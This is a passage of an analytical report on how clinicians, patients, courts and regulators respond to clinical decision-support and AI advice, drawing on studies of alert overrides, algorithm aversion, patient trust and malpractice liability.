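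Doctors did make this distinction in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. These alerts appeared when a doctor prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Only 2,361 alerts appeared between 2020 and 2024, and doctors overrode 37 percent of them. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had a record of earlier use, but only 4 percent (37 of 949) when the patient did not. Doctors were evidently reading the genetic alerts, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that rarity made the difference.

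Overriding alerts without reading them is dangerous. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. They estimate that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress 52 to 70 percent of its allergy alerts by accounting for drugs the patient has already tolerated. Making alerts less intrusive is not enough. In Arts and colleagues' trial, Dutch GPs left most of their small notifications unopened.

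### Losing confidence after a mistake

Alert fatigue builds up over many false alarms, but people can also turn against a system after seeing it make a few mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out that researchers use the term in two ways. Some apply it to any disapproval of algorithms, while others reserve it for cases where the algorithm is recognisably the better option, and aversion is clearly a mistake only in this second sense.

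One reason for the aversion is that people expect a person to learn from an error and a machine to repeat it. This is correct for rule-based software. A program that treats an angina drug as a sign of high blood pressure will do so for every patient taking that drug until somebody corrects the rule. But a doctor who knows about the fault can allow for it and still use the program for other patients.

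High stakes may make people less willing to follow a rule. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, describes experiments by Arkes and colleagues in which participants could use a simple decision rule to make predictions. Those offered rewards for good performance used the rule less and did worse. Participants used it more when warned that abandoning it would be counterproductive.

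The evidence for aversion among clinicians is mixed. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge 21 vignettes each, with AI advice that was deliberately wrong in 11. After each vignette, the participants learned whether the advice had been right. Their trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell by an average of 0.027 points per vignette, or about half a point from the first to the last, and it fell in only one of the two sets of vignettes. This is a very mild reaction to advice that was wrong more than half the time, though no real patients were at risk.

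In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from another clinician. Experienced specialists may be harder to persuade. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for disease in the lining of the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 percent of cases, and the experienced ones were especially reluctant to follow the AI. The study attributes this to algorithm aversion, but confident experts might discount a colleague's opinion just as much.

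Clinicians often cannot tell whether a system was wrong. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a study of a tool that estimates cancer risk, notes that GPs see few patients with possible cancer and so get little feedback on the tool's errors. Clinicians may judge a system by whether it agrees with what they already believe. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), intensive care clinicians reviewed an AI system's treatment advice for sepsis. Eight said they expected it to repeat the guidelines. One, surprised by a recommendation to start drugs that raise blood pressure, said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". Five judged its advice against their own practice.

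This is a problem for any system that departs from a guideline for a good reason, because the departure looks like an error. The doctor treating the man with angina might lose confidence in software that withheld the beta agonist, unless the screen also showed his heart condition.

### Advice that clinicians can adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could change its forecasts, and their final forecasts were more accurate as a result. They apparently wanted some control over the result, but being able to make small changes was enough, and allowing larger ones made little difference.

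If doctors respond in the same way, a system built to follow a guideline could put them off even when it is usually right. Suppose it recommends a standard dose that a doctor considers slightly too high for a frail patient. If she can only accept or reject the recommendation, she may reject it and lose the rest of the advice with it. Letting her lower the dose within safe limits would keep most of the benefit. Such adjustments work less well for yes-or-no advice, such as whether to start an anticoagulant, although she could still schedule the next review earlier.

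Letting doctors adjust recommendations can also lead to worse decisions. The forecasters benefited because the freedom to adjust persuaded them to use a model they would otherwise have ignored. But a doctor who would have followed good advice anyway can only make it worse by changing it. Meehl's and Grove's findings about experts and formulas suggest that this would happen fairly often.

Researchers do not appear to have run a direct test, which would give some doctors advice they could adjust and others the same advice to accept or reject as it stood. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments, which combined different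 amounts of fluid with different uses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand. The AI system did well on sepsis patients overall but poorly on complicated ones like these.

| | Best-rated treatment chosen | If they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
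| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the AI alone. They may also have done better than physicians without advice, but chance could explain that difference (P = 0.077). When the recommendation was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment in 39 percent of cases, for instance by accepting the proposed fluids and changing the other drugs. Physicians without advice chose those treatments in 26 percent of cases, but this difference could also be due to chance. Neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further from the recommendation.

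The experiment therefore shows that doctors can turn weak advice into a good plan. Every group was free to adjust the advice, so the experiment could not test whether that freedom made doctors more willing to use it.

Pardoux and Kerasidou want software to show all the options it considered, and mainly to explain which ones follow a guideline and why the others do not. Sivaraman and colleagues' findings raise a doubt about showing several options, because physicians who saw two or three tended to pick one from the list whether the list was good or bad, and some found conflicting suggestions frustrating. But the lists in that study did not include the explanations Pardoux and Kerasidou propose.

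### What clinicians say would earn their trust

Control also comes up when researchers ask clinicians what they want. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies and grouped the influences on trust into eight themes:

- system transparency
- training and familiarity
- system usability
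- clinical reliability
- credibility and validation
- ethical considerations, including legal liability
- human-centric design
- customization and control

The last theme is clinicians' ability to adapt a tool to local needs, ask questions about it and make the final decision themselves. Users of one sepsis warning system mentioned being able to customize it, along with their own experience of it and colleagues' recommendations. In a Chinese study, clinicians saw a diagnostic system as a threat to their professional autonomy and complained that having to click through it disrupted their work.

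Nineteen of the 27 studies relied on semi-structured interviews, often with a few dozen clinicians or fewer. Interviews are good for discovering concerns designers have not thought of, but they cannot establish which of the eight themes matters most, or whether a system that satisfied all of them would change what clinicians do.

Some of what clinicians ask for would not help them tell good advice from bad. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor in neonatal care preferred one type of explanation because it fitted "my ground truth". An explanation that fits what a doctor already thinks is reassuring even if the doctor is wrong. Almost all the physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) also wanted to keep consulting a colleague, even when they agreed with the AI.

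Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, looked at whether clinicians would trust an AI system as accurate as a doctor. They surveyed patients and 64 staff at Norwegian clinics that test the function of nerves, muscles and the brain. Respondents read about a nurse technician who examines a patient for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. The technician uses an AI system described as being as accurate as a physician, and decides that the patient does not need to see a specialist. About a fifth of the physicians did not trust this decision as much as their own, and another fifth were uncertain.

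Only 22 physicians took part, so a fifth is four or five people, and they may have objected to a technician making the decision rather than to the AI. But the staff's other answers suggest accuracy was not their main worry. Seventy percent were concerned about who would be responsible if something went wrong and 63 percent about becoming dependent on AI, while 25 percent feared more diagnostic errors.

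Fifty-two percent of the staff also said they would trust a system more if it had been developed in Norway, and 61 percent if it had been trained on Norwegian data. The preference for Norwegian data is sensible, because a model tends to work better on patients like those in its training data. The developer's nationality is a much weaker indicator of how well a system will work. Staff also wrote that bad experiences with one AI system had reduced their trust in such systems generally, so they can end up distrusting a good system because of an earlier one's faults.

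### Ratings and behaviour

Clinicians' actions may not match what they say about trust. In a questionnaire with 41 respondents, *Towards HCXAI* by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez found that healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust. Yet some of the Norwegian physicians doubted a decision made with an AI system that was described as being as accurate as they were. Clinicians may care about a proper clinical trial but place little faith in a questionnaire's statement that a system is accurate.

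Such caution would be reasonable. Tun et al. list colleagues' recommendations among the things that build trust, and these can be better evidence if the colleagues have used the system for a year and checked its advice. If they are all repeating the manufacturer's presentation, additional endorsements add no evidence beyond the first.

A vignette study changes one detail and keeps the rest the same, so it can show what raises or lowers people's ratings. But the ratings are a poor guide to what people will do. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in correct ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16 percent of the correct ones, although this figure may be slightly too high because the researchers counted missing answers as rejections. Most participants were nurses, who do not usually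 make such diagnoses.

The radiologists in *Do as AI say* rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI system. But inaccurate advice labelled as coming from AI still misled physicians, so a physician can express distrust of AI and still follow its advice. The experiment also used vignettes, which leave out much of what makes clinicians ignore advice at work, such as the many alerts they have already dismissed that day.

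Clinicians may follow a poor system and ignore a good one if familiarity and colleagues' opinions influence them more than accuracy does. Suppose doctors at two hospitals choose the right treatment for 80 of every 100 patients without help. The first hospital has a familiar, popular system that is right for only 70 percent of patients. If the doctors follow it for 90 patients and use their own judgement for 10, they treat 63 + 8 = 71 correctly. The second hospital has a new system that is right for 90 percent of patients, but its doctors are wary and follow it for only 50, so they treat 45 + 40 = 85 correctly. If they followed it for 90, they would treat 89 correctly. These totals hold if doctors are no more likely to follow the advice when it is right. The first system would score higher in a staff survey about trust, although the doctors there would treat nine more patients correctly without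 it.

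## How patients judge decisions made with AI

Patients influence whether a doctor can act on a system's advice, because they can decline a drug, insist on a scan or move to another practice. Few can check whether a recommendation is medically right, so they judge it by what they can see, such as whether a doctor was involved and whether anyone seemed to consider their circumstances.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

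Guideline panels write for a typical patient, but many people do not consider themselves typical. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) gave the name "uniqueness neglect" to the resulting concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances.

The researchers first showed that people resist medical AI even when it performs as well as a doctor. In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with about 26 percent when a computer would. In other experiments, people would pay less for automated care, and they cared less about differences in performance when the provider was a machine. Making an AI system more accurate may therefore win over fewer patients than the same improvement by a doctor.

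Longoni and colleagues ran five further experiments to find the cause. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and uniqueness neglect helped to explain the resistance statistically. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI care as personalised, when people were choosing for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

People apparently think standard treatment is good enough for others. But a patient can feel unique without differing in any medically relevant way. The man with atrial fibrillation who has fallen four times is right to worry that a program with no field for falls will give him the wrong recommendation. A man with no such complication who rejects the anticoagulant because he feels unlike other patients only raises his risk of a stroke. The effect of the word "personalised" is also worrying, because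 a company can change its description without changing its software. The anticoagulant program adds up each patient's own points, so its makers could call it personalised even though it doesn't account for falls.

In 2020 Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed the published data and found that people preferred a human provider only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They argued that being a machine counts against a provider, much as a high price does, but that good performance can make up for it. The two sides largely agree that the data show a preference for humans, which evidence of better performance by the AI can outweigh.

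Later researchers seem to have extended the idea more often than they have repeated the original experiments. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study by Frank and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they believed that clinicians would not consider their unique characteristics. An inattentive doctor may make a patient feel just as average as a machine would. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people also resist medical AI because they find algorithms hard to understand and overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions.

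The fear of being treated as average can also make the advice worse, because patients who expect software to ignore personal details may leave them out. Bartsch (2026), in *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers*, describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their report, and others believed a chatbot would. The reports for the chatbot were shorter (229 characters on average, compared with 256) and less useful for judging how urgent the case was. The researchers suggest uniqueness neglect as one reason, though worries about privacy could have the same effect.

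### A ranking built on someone else's goal

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used IBM's Watson for Oncology to argue that software can get every medical fact right and still fail a patient who has an ordinary disease but wants something unusual from treatment. Watson ranked cancer treatments by how long people survived free of the disease. McDougall objected that this ranking depends on valuing long life, which the patient has not chosen and the screen does not present as a choice. The doctor and patient may believe that the computer has simply calculated the right answer.

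Suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months to live on average, 8 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives 20 months, 1 of them with severe side effects. A ranking by length of life puts A first because it counts every month equally for every patient. If a good month is worth 1 to the patient and a month with severe side effects is worth *w*, then A is worth 16 + 8*w* and B is worth 19 + *w*. B is better for anyone whose *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

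McDougall argues that a patient's values should shape Watson's ranking of treatments. A doctor can discuss the ranked list with the patient and choose the second option, but McDougall thinks this comes too late, and research on anchoring gives that view some support. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" systems, which can incorporate each patient's goals. Such a system could ask the patient about side effects and length of life before ranking the treatments.

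In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, a reply to McDougall in the same journal, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that Watson is machine learning and not AI. That distinction matters little to a patient reading the list, but his other two objections are more substantial. He thinks such software is well placed to include patients' values, and better placed than overworked oncologists. He also argues that Watson supplies evidence as advice, and the doctor and patient make the decision. The problem existed before the software, because doctors have always been able to steer patients by how they present the options.

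The distinction between advice and decisions protects patients only if doctors treat the ranking as advice, and doctors under time pressure do not always do so. Di Nucci himself worries that including the patient's values could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. In the example, a doctor who sees only "treatment B" cannot tell whether B ranks first because of the trial results or because the patient dislikes side effects. The software could avoid most of this confusion by listing the months of life and the months of side effects separately from the ranking.

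Asking patients for their preferences first is also difficult in practice, because few people know how they would value a month of severe side effects until they have lived through one, and their answer may change as the illness progresses. A system that asked only once and stored the answer would replace the developer's fixed value with a patient's answer that may be out of date.

### What makes an AI diagnosis acceptable

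Patients who are asked directly what they want from medical AI can say that everything is important. In a conjoint experiment, they instead choose between packages whose features vary at random. Researchers can use thousands of these choices to work out how much each feature influences them.

Bracic and colleagues used this method with 3,000 US adults in December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits and picked one from each pair. For example, one visit might offer an AI system better than a specialist but no clinician, while the other might offer a clinician and an AI system that is only as good as a general practitioner but is approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US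 regulator of medical devices.

Because the features varied at random, visits with and without a clinician were otherwise the same on average. So if respondents chose visits with a clinician more often, it was because of the clinician.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance that respondents chose the visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
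| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent US hospital group | No such certification | +11.1 |
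| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

The 18.4-point figure for a clinician means that respondents chose about 59 percent of the visits with a clinician and 41 percent of those without one. But in about half of the pairs, both visits or neither had a clinician, so this could not affect the choice. When only one visit had a clinician, respondents must have chosen it about 68 percent of the time.

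Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most. That conclusion depends on comparing against an AI system worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Moving from a system as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than including a clinician adds. A hospital choosing between two acceptable systems might therefore reassure patients more by keeping a clinician in the room than by buying the better system.

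The experiment does not show why respondents wanted a clinician present. Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician's presence as a proxy for oversight, but respondents were told only that a clinician was there. Some may have wanted a person to check the diagnosis, and others someone to talk to. Every visit also involved AI, so respondents could not choose a doctor working without it.

Two of the smaller results are awkward for hospitals. Certification by the local hospital persuaded respondents least, although only a local check can show whether a system works on that hospital's patients. Respondents also reacted no worse to an AI system trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy people than to one they knew nothing about. They may have assumed the worst about the unknown system, or not realised that the first system could misjudge a rash on dark skin.

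*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) applied a similar method to information labels, short summaries that tell patients what a device does and how well it works. The study recruited 340 US patients through a website for research volunteers and asked them to compare 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation. The labels varied in eight kinds of information. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a statement that the patient's own provider had verified the results, and evidence of an improvement on usual care each made patients more likely to trust the device, by 14.1 to 19.3 percent. Details of data privacy and how the company managed safety problems had less influence.

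Zhu's labels described oversight more precisely than the rash experiment did, since they mentioned a provider who had verified the result. Patients valued this too, which suggests that they want someone to check the result as well as be present. Regulatory approval mattered relatively more to patients on the labels than in the rash experiment, where it mattered much less than having a clinician involved. But the rash experiment compared approval with an explicit "no", while labels without approval did not mention it. The patients, devices and risks also differed.

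In both experiments, participants received clear facts about the system and had no reason to doubt them. Bracic and colleagues note that clinics rarely give patients this information. A patient who did read that a system was "better than a specialist" would have to take it on trust, so a manufacturer's exaggerated figure could persuade them as much as a true one.

### Doctors who use AI

Patients may also form an opinion of the doctor who uses the system. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for a family doctor. One group saw an advertisement that did not mention AI. The other three groups saw the same advertisement with an added statement that the doctor used AI for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

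| Average rating | AI not mentioned | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, by between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The largest drops were in willingness to make an appointment with a doctor who used AI for diagnosis or treatment.

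People also gave lower ratings to a doctor who used AI only for paperwork, which fear of being treated as an average case cannot easily explain. None of the ratings differed significantly between the three kinds of AI use, so participants may have reacted more to the word "AI" than to what the doctor did with it. They may also have disliked any doctor who advertises software. A fifth group, whose advertisement mentioned a new ultrasound machine, would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

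Patients are more relaxed about AI when they talk about their own doctors. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a group discussion study, participants mostly said that their opinion of their provider would not change if the provider used AI. Many saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Some based their view of the doctor on years of personal contact, which an advertisement cannot offer. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at a single hospital, found that patients had slightly more confidence in doctors alone than in doctors supported by an LLM, but chance could explain the difference. They had clearly less confidence in an LLM alone.

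How a doctor uses AI matters more to people when they learn about it in detail. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 63 percent placed most trust in a physician who diagnosed a complex case alone. Another 27 percent preferred a physician who made a diagnosis first and then consulted AI, and only 8 percent wanted the AI to go first and the physician to check it. Many hospital systems use this least popular order, showing a recommendation as soon as the doctor opens the record. Pardoux and Kerasidou propose that clinicians enter their own opinion first, which would suit these respondents better.

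Schaffernak (2026) similarly found that AI support seemed more acceptable when it helped with analysis rather than the decision, or when the physician visibly remained independent. Urgency may change these preferences. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) summarises two workshops with 34 adults in Queensland, Australia. In long-term care scenarios, their trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 7 when they knew less about how the AI and their data would be used. In short-term care scenarios, similar uncertainty did not deter them, and they rated the benefit of AI higher, at 6.0 compared with 5.2. They cared more about fast treatment when someone was acutely ill. With so few participants, these numbers are only a rough guide.

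### When the doctor and the system disagree

A doctor who has the final decision can still lose a patient's confidence by overruling an AI system. In a UK project on AI in diabetes care and obstetrics, a patient panel reviewed six consultation scenarios in which a doctor used a decision support system. Panel members thought less of a doctor who disagreed with the system and said they would not know whom to believe. They also wondered what the system was for if the doctor was not going to follow it.

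In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of disagreement between a doctor and an AI system in an experiment with 135 US adults. A chatbot played the doctor because human doctors would have varied too much between sessions. The chatbot, "Dr. Alex", talked with each participant about everyday stress and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on unhelpful patterns of thought. A second AI system, CareBot, then either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

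*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports that participants found the recommendation of a chatbot doctor, Dr. Alex, more credible when an AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, participants saw more medical uncertainty and, more surprisingly, thought the doctor lazier. Both effects of disagreement appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among those who thought machines more accurate and objective than people. But the stakes were low, and participants were judging a chatbot rather than a human doctor.

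The researchers suggest that a doctor should explain why the system might be wrong, for instance because its developers used data from mostly white, Western patients and this patient is neither. This is good advice for any justified deviation, though it isn't a result of the experiment. They also suggest mentioning the disagreement indirectly, by saying that a tool has highlighted some points to explore together. That may keep the patient calm, but a patient who doesn't realise that the system recommended something else can't ask about it.

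Two larger experiments help show whether patients object to the disagreement itself or to what the doctor does next. In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023), 730 UK adults imagined seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. A computer program approved by the National Health Service listed several possible causes, most of them harmless, and recommended a test to rule out a serious one. The doctor either ordered the test or did not.

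When the test was non-invasive, participants were about 20 points more satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the doctor who followed the program. After they learned what the patient had, the gap was about 31 points if the disease was serious and still 17 points if it was not, although skipping the test had done no harm in that case. Participants who were more worried about the symptoms gave lower ratings to the doctor who skipped the test, but worry made little difference to their ratings of the doctor who ordered it.

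Following the program in this experiment always meant more testing, so participants may have been rewarding caution rather than obedience. They were also more satisfied when the program recommended an invasive test, which Nurek and Kostopoulou had not expected. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) separated caution from obedience by having the doctor disagree with the AI in both directions. They asked 1,606 US adults to imagine a lung cancer scan that showed a small lump. In one version, the AI estimated a cancer risk of 5 to 15 percent and recommended more imaging at once, while the radiologist estimated 1 to 2 percent and recommended a repeat scan in six months. In another, the two swapped positions. In other versions, both recommended waiting, or the radiologist recommended waiting without AI.

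Participants agreed less with a radiologist who departed from the AI's recommendation only when the radiologist recommended less testing. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average agreement was 4.01 in that case, compared with 4.63 when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, 4.55 when the radiologist and the AI agreed, and 4.57 without AI. Chance could explain the differences among the last three. Only 48 percent would have followed the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI, compared with 63 to 65 percent in the other groups.

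This does not necessarily mean that participants trusted the AI more than the radiologist. A patient who doesn't know which is right could average the midpoints of the two ranges, (10 + 1.5) ÷ 2, and get a risk of about 6 percent, which is still in the range for which the scenario recommended immediate further imaging. Wanting the extra scan is a reasonable response to conflicting advice when a missed cancer seems much worse than an unnecessary scan.

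Participants' general attitudes to medicine also mattered. About 40 percent were "maximisers", who usually prefer to take action, and 19 percent were "minimisers", who prefer to wait. Compared with people in between, maximisers agreed less with a radiologist who recommended less than the AI did. Minimisers agreed less with a radiologist who recommended more than the AI did, but did not agree significantly more with one who recommended less. Even patients who generally want less medicine may hesitate to turn down a test once an AI has recommended it.

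Current evidence suggests that patients think more highly of a doctor who follows the system than of one who overrides it, at least when overriding means doing less. People asked to judge a doctor as jurors also tend to be harsher on one who rejected correct advice. The patients' preference is a problem for justified deviations, which often consist of leaving out something the guideline recommends, such as withholding an anticoagulant from the man with four falls or stopping one of the 12 drugs of the woman with five diseases. Patients say they want a doctor who is visibly independent of the system, but they may think less of a doctor who acts on that independence.

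A doctor's general reputation for agreeing with AI seems to matter less. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read an online profile stating that a doctor's diagnoses agreed 90 percent of the time with either AI systems or human experts. Neither statement significantly changed how credible they found the doctor or whether they intended to visit. Patients may care about disagreement mainly when it concerns their own case.

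None of these experiments included a doctor stopping the system from harming someone. A study could have the software recommend a beta agonist to a man with angina and the doctor reject it and explain why. Patients might well trust that doctor more than one who never disagrees. The participants also had no history with the doctor. In the two large experiments, they only imagined being patients, and the advice concerned tests, not treatments. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* (2026) says that researchers have lacked a validated questionnaire to measure patients' trust when AI is involved in their care.

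A doctor may disagree with an AI system because of something the patient has said. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants because patients with similar data did best on it. The doctor prefers to monitor the clot without treatment. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding again after bad experiences with anticoagulants, and guidelines do not settle what to do about such small clots. It would be misleading to present this to the patient as a contest between doctor and machine, since the doctor has considered something the patient said that was missing from the system's data. If the doctor explained this, the patient would have less reason to see the disagreement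 as a sign of incompetence.

### Patients who ask an LLM themselves

Some patients consult AI before they see a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), most of the patients interviewed said that consulting AI had strengthened or at least maintained their trust in their physician. One had stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the physician both attributed the pain to recent meals, and the patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis. Others used AI to understand what a hurried doctor had told them. If the doctor and the LLM both draw on the same guideline, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gap in the guideline would mislead them both.

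Patients also have trouble judging the quality of what they read. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes experiments in which participants could not effectively tell AI-generated answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. Landrum (2026) found that people consider licensed clinicians more credible than AI but generally see AI advice as competent. People who are sceptical of medical authority may even rate AI advice more favourably, and are presumably less likely to ask a doctor to check it.

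*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the largest test of what happens when people rely on an LLM directly. Researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. Participants worked through medical scenarios in which they tried to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do.

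| | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used an LLM did no better than those who used a source of their choice. The models could name the condition when they were given the whole scenario, so the participants' poor results came largely from how they and the models interacted. A user can leave out an important symptom or overlook the correct suggestion in a list. Tests in which a program played the patient did not predict these failures.

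All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle such conversations better. But in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right decision far less often in the MEGA-CDP test when it had to ask for the facts than when it received them all at once. For example, the man with COPD and angina might type only that he has become more breathless. Unless the model asks about chest pain, it has no more reason to avoid the beta agonist than a program with no rule about angina.

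## How liability, employers, insurers and regulators shape deference

Clinicians sometimes follow a recommendation they doubt because refusing it would create problems for them or the patient. A doctor may have to defend the refusal in court, a nurse may have to break a hospital rule, or an insurer may stop paying for the care. Regulators, meanwhile, let companies sell many decision-support tools without prior review because they assume clinicians can check the advice and reject it.

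### Guidelines as evidence of negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. In US courts, expert witnesses for each side describe that standard and can cite guidelines. A guideline is only evidence, so a jury can find a doctor negligent for following it when the patient was plainly an exception, or excuse a doctor who had a good reason to depart from it.

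In *Practice guidelines and malpractice litigation* (1995), Hyams and colleagues examined 259 malpractice claims and found that guidelines played a part in 17, counting against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's favour in 4. This gives doctors some reason to worry about departing from a guideline. It does not show that guidelines harm doctors more often than they protect them, because a lawyer who sees that a doctor followed the guideline may never file the claim.

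Decision support may give the patient's lawyer a record of what the software recommended, when the doctor rejected it and the reason she picked from a menu. Without that record, the lawyer has to establish which guideline applied and what it recommended. Suppose the doctor of the man with atrial fibrillation and four falls withholds the anticoagulant, and he has a stroke. His lawyer can show the jury that she overrode the software's recommendation to prescribe it. If she prescribes the drug and he has a serious bleed, the record shows that she followed both the guideline and the software. Either decision may be reasonable, but prescribing is easier to defend. If she overrides the software, a note about his falls would help her, but a default reason of the kind that doctors in Alabama clicked to get past allergy alerts would not.

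### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

An experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented case. As Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it, a patient suffered irreversible brain damage because a radiologist missed a bleed on a CT scan, although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, both before and after receiving the AI's result.

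Nearly 75 percent of the jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the radiologist who read it twice. If the researchers split the jurors evenly between the two versions, the 95 percent confidence interval for this 22-point difference is about 11 to 33 points.

Both radiologists rejected the same correct warning, one of them after reading the scan a second time. The jurors therefore seem to have given credit for the radiologist's care, as well as holding the disagreement with the AI against them. Pardoux and Kerasidou also recommend forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, to reduce automation bias, so the legally safer routine may be medically better here too. But if a radiologist doesn't record that first opinion, it will look to a jury as if they never formed one.

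The second reading also takes time. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein, the study's lead author, said that each practice has to weigh that time against the lower liability. For a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, two extra minutes per scan would add 100 minutes to the day.

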